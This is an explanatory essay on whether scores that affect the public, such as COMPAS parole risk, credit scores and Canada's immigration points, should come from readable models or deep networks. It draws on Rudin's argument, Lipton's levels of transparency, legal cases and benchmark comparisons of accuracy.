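# Should scores the public must understand come from simple models or deep networks?

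## What is a public score, and what makes a scoring model simple?

A public score is a number that an institution calculates for a person, organisation, claim or piece of work, and that affects people outside the institution. Banks score borrowers, courts score defendants, schools score pupils, and online platforms score posts to decide who sees them. Some scores come from rules short enough to print on a page, while others come from deep networks, which are models with many layers of learned weights whose individual steps have no plain meaning. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether a score that the public must understand should ever come from a deep network. Much of the disagreement is about how much accuracy is lost by using a readable rule, and what people gain from being able to read it.

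An evaluation score rates a person, claim, source or piece of work. Canada uses one to rank candidates for skilled immigration, and the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Ranking System (CRS) criteria* give the whole points table, last changed on 3 November 2026. For example, a single applicant might be 32, with a bachelor's degree from abroad, level 9 English in all four language skills, one year of Canadian work at an ordinary wage, and nothing else that earns points. The applicant gets 94 points for age, 120 for the degree, 124 for English and 40 for the work. The table adds 25 for combining the degree with that level of English and 13 for combining it with a year of Canadian work, for a total of 416. Anyone can work out the same total by hand from the table, and can see that the applicant will lose 6 points on turning 33.

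An attribution score represents how much of a result a contributor or source accounts for. Suppose an AI service answers a question using articles from three newspapers and sets aside a dollar for them. With attribution scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the papers would get 50, 30 and 20 cents. These scores are harder to check than a credit score. A bank eventually finds out whether the borrower repaid, but to see how the service would have answered without one of the newspapers, somebody has to run it again with that paper's articles removed.

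### What "understood by the public" could mean

An invented score for news sources will serve as a test case. Every source starts at 50. It gains 10 points for having a corrections policy, gains 30 times the share of its checked claims that fact-checkers found accurate, and loses 5 for each error it has left uncorrected:

score = 50 + 10 × policy + 30 × share accurate − 5 × uncorrected errors

A source with a policy, a share of 0.8 and two uncorrected errors gets 50 + 10 + 24 − 10 = 74.

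People mean several things when they say that the public understands a score like this. Someone may know only which inputs count, for example that the score includes corrections but not the owner's politics. Someone who follows the rule also knows how far each input moves the score, and can see that a corrections policy makes up for exactly two errors. To recompute the 74, a reader needs the formula, the list of checked claims and the verdict on each. A reader may also judge whether the rule is right, which arithmetic can't settle. For example, they may object that the formula takes off 5 points for a wrong football result and the same for a wrong vaccine dose. People can make that objection even if they could not reproduce the score.

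European law leans towards the ability to object to a score. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, so handing over a complex formula is not enough.

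### How each kind of model produces a score

The most readable model is a points table. Doctors estimate stroke risk with one called CHADS2, which Ustun and Rudin (2016) reproduce in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke. The table then converts the total into a risk, from 1.9% at zero points to 18.2% at six. A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and diabetes has three points and a risk of 5.9%. Such tables are old, and *FasterRisk* (2022) traces them to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to predict whether they would succeed on parole. A panel of experts picked the CHADS2 points, but Ustun and Rudin have a computer search for the best small whole numbers, so a table that looks handmade may have taken heavy optimisation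 to produce.

A linear model computes the same sum, but its weights need not be round numbers. It multiplies each input by a weight, such as 0.37 or −2.114, and adds the results. When the score has to be a probability, logistic regression puts the sum s through the formula 1/(1 + e^−s), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, and a sum of 2 becomes about 0.88. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a logistic regression to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a comparatively legible system, because auditors can inspect the weights and see which variables raise a family's score.

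A decision tree replaces the sum with yes-or-no questions. For the news source, the first question is whether the share of accurate claims is above 0.7 and, if it is, the next is whether there are more than three uncorrected errors. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, an end point that holds the score. A tree of depth four has at most 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 leaves, and reaching any of them takes at most four answers. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Breiman (2001) recalled showing an audience of Colorado judges a tree that predicted how long criminal cases took from arraignment to sentencing. One of its splits separated out District N, where delays were longer. On the way out, Breiman heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

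Linear models have an awkward rigidity. If age is an input, every extra year must move the score by the same amount, at 20 as at 70. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, knows of no criminal justice or healthcare model where that is appropriate, since the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. An additive model can follow such a shape. It has the form

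f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

with a separate curve for each input. To get a score, a person reads each curve at the right place and adds up the readings. The curves may be intricate, but as *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) points out, anyone can plot each one and see what that variable contributes. Canada's age column is a curve of this kind cut into steps: for a single applicant it climbs from 0 at 17 to 110 at 20, stays there until 29 and is back at 0 by 45. The 25 points for a degree and good English together break the additive pattern, because they depend on a pair of inputs. Rudin's own test of simplicity is whether the model fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, and additive models and well-optimised trees pass it.

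A nearest-neighbour model stores past cases and gives a new case the score of the most similar one, or the average score of the five or ten most similar, without using a formula for the score. Vector methods measure similarity by representing each item as a list of numbers and comparing the lists by distance, angle or product. For example, the product of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each has length 5, so the cosine of the angle between them is 24/25, or 0.96. A cosine of 1 would mean that they point in the same direction.

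A schoolchild can check that sum, but whether it means anything depends on where the 3 and the 4 came from. If they count how often two articles use the words "tax" and "school", the comparison is easy to understand. Often, though, a neural network supplies the vectors. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes finding a case's nearest neighbours from the activity of a network's hidden layers, so a deep network does everything before the final arithmetic. Rystrøm and colleagues make the same distinction. They class TF-IDF, which weights word counts by how rare each word is, as inspectable, and embedding models, the networks that turn text into vectors, as black boxes. Community Notes, where X's users rate one another's notes on posts, uses neither word counts nor a deep network and learns its vectors from the ratings.

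The word "tree" in a model's name does not guarantee that the model is simple, and neither does the word "vector". A tree ensemble combines hundreds or thousands of trees. In a random forest, each tree casts a vote. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors left by the trees before it, and the score is the sum of their outputs. A boosted model with 800 trees of depth four can have 12,800 leaves, and one person's score can depend on the answers at 3,200 splits, although any one of the trees would fit on Rudin's index card. Breiman, who championed random forests, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F, and called it "a Herculean task" to work out how 100 trees arrived at a vote.

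A deep network starts the same way as a linear model, by multiplying the inputs by weights and adding the results. Each layer computes many of these sums in parallel, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and passes the results to the next layer. After a few layers, the intermediate numbers no longer stand for anything with a name. However, a deep network can use raw data. It could score the news source from the text of its articles, whereas the points formula requires someone to decide what to count and then count it.

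### Lipton's three levels

This ordering by family is only a rough guide, because a model's size can change it. Lipton distinguished three properties that people treat as one when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation, from the inputs and weights to the result, in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third property, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning algorithm. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, but Lipton wrote that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep network would work on a new problem.

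A model can have one of these properties and lack another. *Interpretability in ML*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a tree of depth three trained to recognise handwritten digits, in which each question is about the brightness of one of 784 pixels. Anybody can simulate the tree by answering three questions, but nobody can tell from looking at it why those particular pixels matter. Another tree used features that people recognise, such as the number of corners. Its questions made rough sense (a 4 does have more corners than a 7), but it predicted much worse. In a linear model with 10,000 well-named inputs, by contrast, each weight has a meaning, but no human could do the sum in a reasonable time.

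Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than an overly large version of any of them. Later work mostly accepts this. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) defines a readable model as a simple aggregation of interpretable parts, but concedes that too many features can make a linear model hard to read, and that complexity can do the same to deep trees and forests. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. How much complexity is too much depends partly on people, and researchers can test it on them. For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), researchers showed people formulas and counted how often they picked the right output from multiple choices.

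The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has changed since Lipton defined it. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to the procedure that turns an input into an output. Nearest neighbour qualifies under this reading, because "find the most similar case and copy it" is a clear procedure. But the reading is loose enough to also admit a deep network whose weights anyone can download, since that network follows a fully specified procedure too. Simulation and decomposition matter more to someone disputing a score. Whether training has a unique solution mainly concerns the builder, although it affects whether next year's retraining will produce a different table.

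### Why simple models are readable for different reasons

The philosopher Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, examined the models that everyone agrees are readable and found that they have little in common. People grasp a linear model through the form of its formula. Raising one input by one unit changes the score by the same amount for every person, whatever the starting point. A tree doesn't allow this inference, because one branch can behave differently from the next. People grasp it from the top down, by seeing how it divides the cases into groups. The two kinds of model also share no mathematical property that could explain their readability. Small trees are generally not linear, continuous or monotone (a rising input can push the score up and then down again). The only functions that belong to both families are constants, which give everybody the same score.

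Additive models need two steps: the reader sees that the formula is a sum, and then looks at each curve separately. Räz extracts four things that make any model harder to grasp:

- more inputs
- a larger model
- more complicated curves for single inputs
- more, and more complex, interactions between inputs

Deep networks do badly on all four criteria. Simpler models do better on some than on others. An additive model allows very irregular curves but no interactions, while a small tree has many interactions, all very simple. Räz therefore doubts that anyone can assign a model a single degree of interpretability.

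Lipton suggested that "interpretability" is ill-defined. Räz disagrees and compares it to mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods but checking whether a given proof works is still clear enough. For practical purposes, Räz has the better argument. A public body can't sensibly require a score to reach "interpretability level 7", but it can require a decision tree with at most 16 leaves, or at most ten inputs with a printed curve for each, and say what a reader will be able to do with the result.

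### Published code and after-the-fact explanations

Publishing a model does not make it understandable. In January 2026 Elon Musk promised to release all the code that X uses to recommend posts. According to the release's documentation, as reported in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. A transformer (the type of deep network behind chatbots) based on X's Grok model now predicts which posts each user will engage with. A programmer can read how the parts fit together and still not know why one post outranks another. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted that releasing part of the code would bring clarity, because Grok's role in the ranking remained unclear.

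A readable model can also be kept secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), an earlier paper by Rudin, uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that a company keeps secret. The two problems need different remedies, because a court order to disclose the model would let people understand a ten-line points table but would do very little to help them understand a network with a billion weights.

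A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a second method, such as SHAP or LIME, produces after the fact. Rudin describes the usual sort as a separate model built to replicate most of what the black box does. In the news formula, "minus 10 for two uncorrected errors" is a line of the calculation, but for a deep network the same sentence would be a second model's estimate of what the network did, and that estimate might be good or bad. Lipton says such explanations can convey useful information without any loss of predictive power, but warns that a method tuned to satisfy people may learn to produce plausible but misleading ones.

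### AUC, and two kinds of faithfulness

Comparisons between simple and complex models usually report AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ustun and Rudin compute it as the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative case that the model puts in the right order. Say two borrowers who defaulted had risk scores of 8 and 5, and three who repaid had 6, 3 and 2. That makes six pairs. The borrower with 8 outranks all three repayers and the one with 5 outranks two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

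AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged, even if the scores are supposed to be percentages. For that reason, Ustun and Rudin put calibration first when they build risk scores: among patients told their stroke risk is 5.9%, about 5.9% should have a stroke. AUC is also calculated from the recorded outcomes, so if the records measure the wrong thing, a model can have a high AUC and still mislead.

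A faithful explanation describes what the model computes, while a faithful score tracks what it claims to measure, and a model can have one without the other. Räz draws nearly the same distinction, between understanding a model and understanding the world with it, and deliberately addresses only the first. Lipton retells a well-known medical case in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. The explanation "asthma lowers this patient's score" would have been faithful to the model, but a hospital that used the score to decide who could wait would have put those patients in danger. The opposite also occurs, since a deep network may rank cases very well even though nobody can accurately explain how.

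The invented news score can fail in the same way as the pneumonia model. An outlet might report weather and sport correctly but make up its political stories. If the fact-checkers happened to sample only weather and sport, its share of accurate claims would be 1. With a corrections policy and no recorded errors, it would score 90, the maximum, and rank above the source that scored 74. The sum 50 + 10 + 30 explains the score exactly, but a reader who relied on it to choose a source of political news would be badly misinformed.

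## What is the argument for simple models, and what accountability do they promise?

The best-known argument for simple models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. The journal Nature Machine Intelligence published the final version of *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* in 2019. The paper is about decisions that can badly damage a life, such as those on bail, parole, loans and medical treatment. Its argument has four steps:

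1. People must be able to check and challenge a score that has serious consequences.
2. Post-hoc explanations of an opaque model are too unreliable for that purpose.
3. A readable model can usually predict about as well as an opaque one.
4. So anyone who wants to use an opaque model must first show that no readable model does as well.

Rudin distrusts post-hoc explanations partly because an explanation of a model that nobody can read has to be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, it would be the model, and people could use it instead of the original. An explanation can also reproduce the model's outputs from inputs the model didn't use. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record alone. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so the explanation from a second model fitted to the outputs might be that someone is high-risk because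 they are black, although the first model never used race.

The main example for the claim about accuracy is COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a 137-item questionnaire, used by courts and parole boards in the United States. A computer search on records from Broward County, Florida, produced three rules with error rates similar to those of COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given kind that predict about as well as the best one. This set tends to be large when chance plays a large part in the outcome, and a large, varied set probably includes a readable model.

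Rudin turned the argument into a possible law that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. The first two premises would support a stricter law. If people can't challenge an opaque score, they still can't challenge it when it is slightly more accurate than any readable model's, yet the proposed law would allow it. Rudin had little reason to worry about that in 2019, having never met a high-stakes problem that required a black box. But the proposal therefore depends heavily on the claim about accuracy.

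It is also hard to show that no readable model does as well. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr describe proving whether one exists among the good models as "a challenging practical problem". A search may fail only because it was done badly. Rudin's weaker proposal avoids this by requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. A seller would still gain from putting little effort into the readable model, and Rudin complains that publishing habits already encourage researchers to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. The comparison would be more reliable if outsiders could get the data and try to build a more accurate readable model.

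### Experts and the public

Much of Rudin's case is about expert users. A judge may know that a defendant has joined a drug treatment programme that isn't in the database. To adjust the score for this, the judge needs to know how many points age and past crimes contributed. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this.

However, experts can sometimes work without a readable model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays with help from an opaque system. Highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced the system made the radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate, because they got better at telling when to overrule it. Someone refused a bank loan can't use an explanation this way, because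 they see only one score, have no training in judging it, and can't overrule it.

The same model can also be simple enough for one member of the public and too long for another. Rudin describes a bank that refuses a loan if the applicant meets any of many conditions. A refused applicant needs to see only the condition that applied, for example a recent missed payment together with a high share of accounts in arrears. A journalist checking whether the bank lends fairly needs the whole list, which may run to several pages, too long for the journalist's readers.

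Experts inside an institution usually have access that the public lacks. Northpointe, the owner of COMPAS, said that every agency using its tools could already see the variables, logic and scoring. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, replied that "the agency" does not include the person being scored. Justice Wendlandt raised the same problem in a Massachusetts case about another parole tool. According to EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, she observed that the board knew how the tool worked and its maker presumably did too, and asked whether only the applicant had to rely on outside studies.

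### Glenn Rodríguez's COMPAS score

Rebecca Wexler's *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017) describes a prisoner who couldn't contest a secret score. In 2016 the parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, who was held in upstate New York and had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez found that one of the inputs was wrong. But Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret, so he couldn't show how the error had affected his score, and nobody corrected it. In 2017 he returned to the board with the same score and won release by arguing that he should be freed despite it. Wexler thinks he might have gone home much earlier if he could have contested the calculation.

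The model's complexity probably wasn't what stopped Rodríguez. COMPAS's documentation suggests that people could read the model if they had it, and Rudin and colleagues report that Northpointe described it as logistic regression on a small set of transformed inputs. A ten-line points table under the same claim of secrecy would have left him just as stuck. He also didn't strictly need the weights, because somebody could have entered the correct answer and printed the new score. That is possible with any model, including a deep network.

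Simple models are harder to keep secret. Rudin points out that outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a very short formula, which gives a company a reason to make its product complicated. Six years after the Rodríguez case, the law professor Martha Rayner was still objecting, in a *Times Union* op-ed summarised by Fordham Law News (2023), to the lack of transparency around the version of COMPAS that New York's parole board uses.

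### What it takes to hold a score to account

A simple model matters much more for some accountability activities than for others. To recompute a score, a person needs the model and their own inputs. They can do this even for a deep network if the institution publishes the code and weights and says which version it ran. With a points table, they can add up the score by hand, without trusting anyone's software.

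Finding a wrong input takes even less, since Rodríguez did it without seeing the model. People need to see the record the institution holds on them, and then someone has to rerun the score. A short list of inputs helps, because there is less to get wrong. Rudin estimated that if clerks mistype 1% of answers, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error. For 130 independent answers, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. The chance of an error affecting the risk score is lower, because most of the items assess a person's needs and don't feed into that score, as equivant (Northpointe's trading name) pointed out in its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*. The score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 items, which brings the chance down to about 23%, and for a model with three inputs it would be 3%.

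People most need a simple model when they want to dispute a weight, because it gives them a specific number to challenge. In the invented formula for news sources, a critic can say that an uncorrected error should lower a source's score by 10 points instead of 5, and anyone with the inputs can work out which sources would move up or down. In a deep network, the effect of one more error depends on the rest of the input, so no single number represents it. An auditor could estimate the average effect by changing the input many times. But if the public decided that the effect was too small, the institution would have no number to change, and would have to retrain the network and measure again.

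To test for bias, an outsider needs to know many people's scores, what happened to them afterwards, and which group they belong to. The news organisation ProPublica obtained such data for Broward County and in 2016 accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a reply by criminologists, rejected the accusation as bad statistics. Both sides had to argue without the formula. This mattered a great deal for ProPublica's conclusion that being black raised a person's score even after accounting for age, sex and criminal record, because ProPublica had to guess how the score depended on age.

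Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, plotted COMPAS scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age. Northpointe's guide gave an equation that multiplied age by a fixed weight, so these points should have formed a straight line. They formed a curve, which undermined ProPublica's guess. The researchers could find the flaw only because ProPublica had published its data and code. With the formula, anyone could have looked up the age term. Even the full formula wouldn't show whether the score makes more mistakes about one group, since that depends on what people go on to do. A simple model that uses only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

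People need documents to find out who chose a rule, and the type of model makes little difference. In a law article on how developers build tools for predicting reoffending, Eaglin finds that they make judgments about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment with no law to guide them. A readable formula doesn't reveal who made those judgments or why, and it may even hide some of them. For example, in the search that produced the three rules for Broward County, somebody had to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. At a setting of 0.01, the search keeps an extra rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The setting doesn't appear in the finished rules, so an institution that wanted to be accountable for it would have to publish it separately and say who chose it.

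### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia model that Lipton described is the standard example of a flaw that a readable model exposed. Caruana and colleagues wanted to help a hospital decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat as outpatients. Sankaran (2024) recounts in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* that their model predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.857, but it rated asthmatic patients as safer than others because they had benefited from extra treatment.

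The AUC did not reveal this flaw, since a model that learned the pattern would do better on a test drawn from the same records. The researchers found it because they could see what a model had learned. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that they had also trained a more interpretable rule-based algorithm, and a doctor who reads a rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death can see that something is wrong. The researchers could also edit Caruana's own model to remove the link before anyone used the model.

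Reading the model would not have exposed the flaw if nobody had known that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. People can also find such flaws without a simple model. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to look for the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of machine, and acknowledges that "even an explainable model" would have revealed the problem. Readable models have a clearer advantage in making repairs. A doctor can flatten the asthma curve in an additive model without changing the other curves, whereas in a deep network the same pattern may be spread over thousands of weights that also do other things.

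### Readable rules with bad inputs

A rule that everyone can understand may still be a bad rule. Burgess's 1928 parole table marked prisoners down for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". A modern reader immediately sees the prejudice, which is a good reason to publish such tables. The total score alone would have hidden it from a parole board.

Louisiana uses a risk score called TIGER to bar some prisoners from seeking parole, although corrections officials and university researchers developed it to decide which prisoners needed classes, therapy or job training. Since August 2024, state law has made anyone rated a moderate or high risk ineligible for parole. ProPublica and Verite News reported in 2025 that most of the inputs are fixed facts about the past, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, and that none reflects what a prisoner has done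 to reform. Calvin Alexander, who is 70 and nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, had a clean disciplinary record and had enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing, officials told him in a letter that his score had made him ineligible.

Alexander says that prisoners have no idea how the scores work. A printed points table would show him which parts of his past had counted against him, but he would still have no hearing and no way to lower the number. Before the new law, board members could question a score. In 2021, one questioned the score of Alonzo Allen, who had the same score as Alexander and a similar record. The board released Allen, who has since stayed sober and found steady work. One success is little evidence of TIGER's overall accuracy, but the board's power to question scores was useful, and the legislature removed it without changing the score.

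### Can a track record replace inspection?

Some philosophers doubt that people need to see inside a model to trust it. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that scientists can show that an opaque method is reliable without understanding it, much as they can with microscopes, if other methods provide independent checks. Public scores sometimes get such checks. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google reported good air quality, using ratings from the company BreezoMeter, while several other models showed dangerous pollution and people found ash on their cars. Outsiders caught the mistake without seeing the model, but they never learned what caused it.

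A parole score is harder to check this way. Nobody finds out whether a person who stayed in prison would have reoffended, so the errors that harm prisoners most never appear in the records. And a tool that is right on average can still be wrong about one person because of a mistyped answer. Doboszewski and Elder use the philosopher Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, and how a particular run went, including its input data. Rodríguez's problem was in the particular run, and no track record would have revealed it. The demand for inspection is therefore strongest for scores about individual people, and weaker for scores about things like air quality, which others can measure for themselves.

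### The dispute since 2024

Rudin has since been more specific about where the argument applies. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) want readable models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions, especially where outcomes are noisy and studies of similar problems have found readable models accurate. They would accept a black box if it is 100% accurate, if nobody needs a reason for its output, or if there is no practical way to build a readable model. Rudin added in 2025 that neural networks dominate vision and language, where the right answer usually involves little chance. The argument may therefore be weaker for public scores that depend on understanding an article's text.

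The same group can now list all the good models of certain simple kinds, where older methods returned only one. For the COMPAS data, an algorithm produced the 1,365 best small decision trees. A regulator could search such a list to test a company's claim that no fairer model is as accurate. But two trees with almost the same accuracy can disagree about the same defendant, which raises a new question of accountability. *Position* (2024), a paper on explanation tools, suggests choosing among equally good models by their robustness, their fit with expert knowledge or how far they reduce discrimination. These criteria can conflict, so somebody still has to choose, and a defendant who fares worse under the chosen model can reasonably ask who chose it.

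Rudin's critics mostly dispute the claim about explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) points out that the same scepticism would count against explanations from human experts, and calls for testing post-hoc methods instead of abandoning them. Hatherley and colleagues propose combining these methods with "institutional explanations" of who designed a system, how they tried to avoid bias and how they worked with its users. Institutional explanations would help people find out who chose the rule, but they wouldn't have told Rodríguez how the wrong answer had affected his score.

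Experiments have also given the critics a case where it is unclear how Rudin's proposed law would apply. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 against 0.900 for an additive model, and explanations of the black box lost little of what the additive model would have shown. Whether the law would allow that black box depends on whether 0.017 counts as a difference in performance, and Rudin's 2019 proposal doesn't set a threshold.

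*Epistemic Compression* (2026) offers a different argument for simple models, based on how conditions change after an institution starts using a model. In its review of published comparisons, simple models did better in 80% of the cases where conditions had shifted. They also need less data to update. The 80% figure covers only high-stakes fields that publish such tests, so it may not hold elsewhere. According to the paper, its argument would be refuted if foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) consistently beat simple scores in prospective trials by 2031.

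## How much accuracy does a simple model give up?

On tables of numbers and categories, a good additive model often comes within 0.01 AUC of the best opaque model. Linear models fall further behind, and on images the gap is very large. Rudin's proposed law depends on how much accuracy simple models give up, but most of the well-known evidence that the loss is close to zero dates from before 2023, when deep networks still performed only moderately well on tables.

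### Where the claim of no loss came from

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, reviews studies in which people predicted an outcome from a handful of numbers. In one study, judges read ten facts about each of 90 psychology students at the University of Illinois and predicted their grades. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A regression, which calculates a weight for each fact from past cases, reached 0.57 on new students. Dawes then put the facts on a common scale and added them up, and the totals had a correlation of 0.60. Random weights with the right signs averaged 0.51.

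Equal weights did well because the facts tended to go together. A student with high test scores usually had good earlier grades too, so most sensible weightings ranked the students similarly. With only 90 students, a regression also fits its weights partly to chance patterns. Equal weights did clearly worse in another study, which used a personality test to tell neurotic from psychotic patients. They reached 0.34, while regression reached 0.46. The results showed that exact weights often matter little, but Dawes had no modern black box for comparison, so they didn't show whether curves and interactions matter.

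Forty years later, Dressel and Farid (2018) found much the same in criminal justice. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, they used records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, the source of Rudin's three rules. A logistic regression with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, had an accuracy of 66.8%, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. COMPAS may just be a weak model, so beating it proves little about complexity in general, but a non-linear model that Dressel and Farid trained on seven inputs did no better, at 65.2%.

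*Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) proposes making a rule for bail decisions by picking a few inputs, fitting a regression, and rounding the weights to small whole numbers. The resulting rule uses only the defendant's age and record of missed court dates, yet it did about as well as a random forest trained on every available input. The method also worked well in 22 other domains. The bail result is partly an estimate because, as with parole, nobody can check the predictions for people who stayed in jail.

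Rudin's most-used example comes from lending. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data on 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit and invited teams to build and explain a black box that predicted missed payments. Rudin's team instead entered a readable model that combines small sub-scores for different parts of a person's credit history. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin and Radin report that deep networks and classical statistical models differed by less than 1% in accuracy on this data, a difference within the margin of error.

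In the largest test, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families from the Fragile Families study, with 12,942 variables collected between a child's birth and the age of nine (*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, 2020). The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A regression using four inputs chosen by a researcher who knew the field did only slightly worse.

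In 2022, *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?* by Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared tree ensembles with deep networks on 45 datasets, trying hundreds of settings for each model. The tree ensembles were more accurate. Useless columns made the networks less accurate, and the networks tended to learn patterns that were too smooth. The study gives institutions a reason to avoid deep networks on tabular data. Large tree ensembles aren't simple either, so it doesn't support choosing a points table over boosted trees, although people often cite it in favour of simple models.

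### Simple models on 51 datasets

For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) checked 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. Those they removed included duplicates, artificial data and image data stored as tables. They ran 16 kinds of model on the 51 datasets, with up to 201 settings each, and rated them with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. After they tuned each model and combined its best versions, a linear model had a rating of 919. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model that builds its curves from many tiny trees and can add terms for pairs of inputs, had 1,292. LightGBM, a boosted ensemble, had 1,532, and the best neural network, RealMLP, had 1,569.

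When two models are d Elo points apart, the stronger model's expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). RealMLP's 650-point lead over the linear model corresponds to winning about 98% of the time, and its 277-point lead over the additive model to about 83%. These percentages don't show how much more accurate RealMLP is, because a win counts the same whatever its margin. A model that was better by 0.001 on every dataset would win 100% of the time.

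AUC measures the margin. An improvement of 0.02 means that the better model puts 20 more of every 1,000 positive-negative pairs in the right order. Erickson and colleagues also published the AUC for each dataset:

| What the model predicts | Linear | Additive | Best of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble repaying home-equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Serious late payment ("Give Me Some Credit") | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
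| Default on a credit card | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Bad credit risk (German bank data) | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Customers leaving a company | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.932 |
| Drivers accepting a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

The home-equity dataset has 10,459 rows, the same number as FICO's. On it, the linear model gets 15 fewer pairs per 1,000 right than the best model. The additive model gets only 2 fewer, which is well within the uncertainty of about 5. The FICO result therefore still held against the models of 2025, provided that the readable model could fit curves and not just straight lines.

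In the credit-card and departing-customer rows, the linear model loses 43 and 116 pairs per 1,000, and the additive model recovers nearly all of them. Most of this loss occurred because the linear model can't fit curves. An institution could avoid it by publishing an additive model, which people can still read.

The coupon dataset is different because whether a driver accepts a coupon can depend on the combination of destination, company in the car and time of day, and a sum of separate curves misses much of that. Even with terms for some pairs of features, the additive model loses 45 pairs per 1,000. The dataset comes from a 2017 paper, co-written by Rudin, about learning readable sets of rules.

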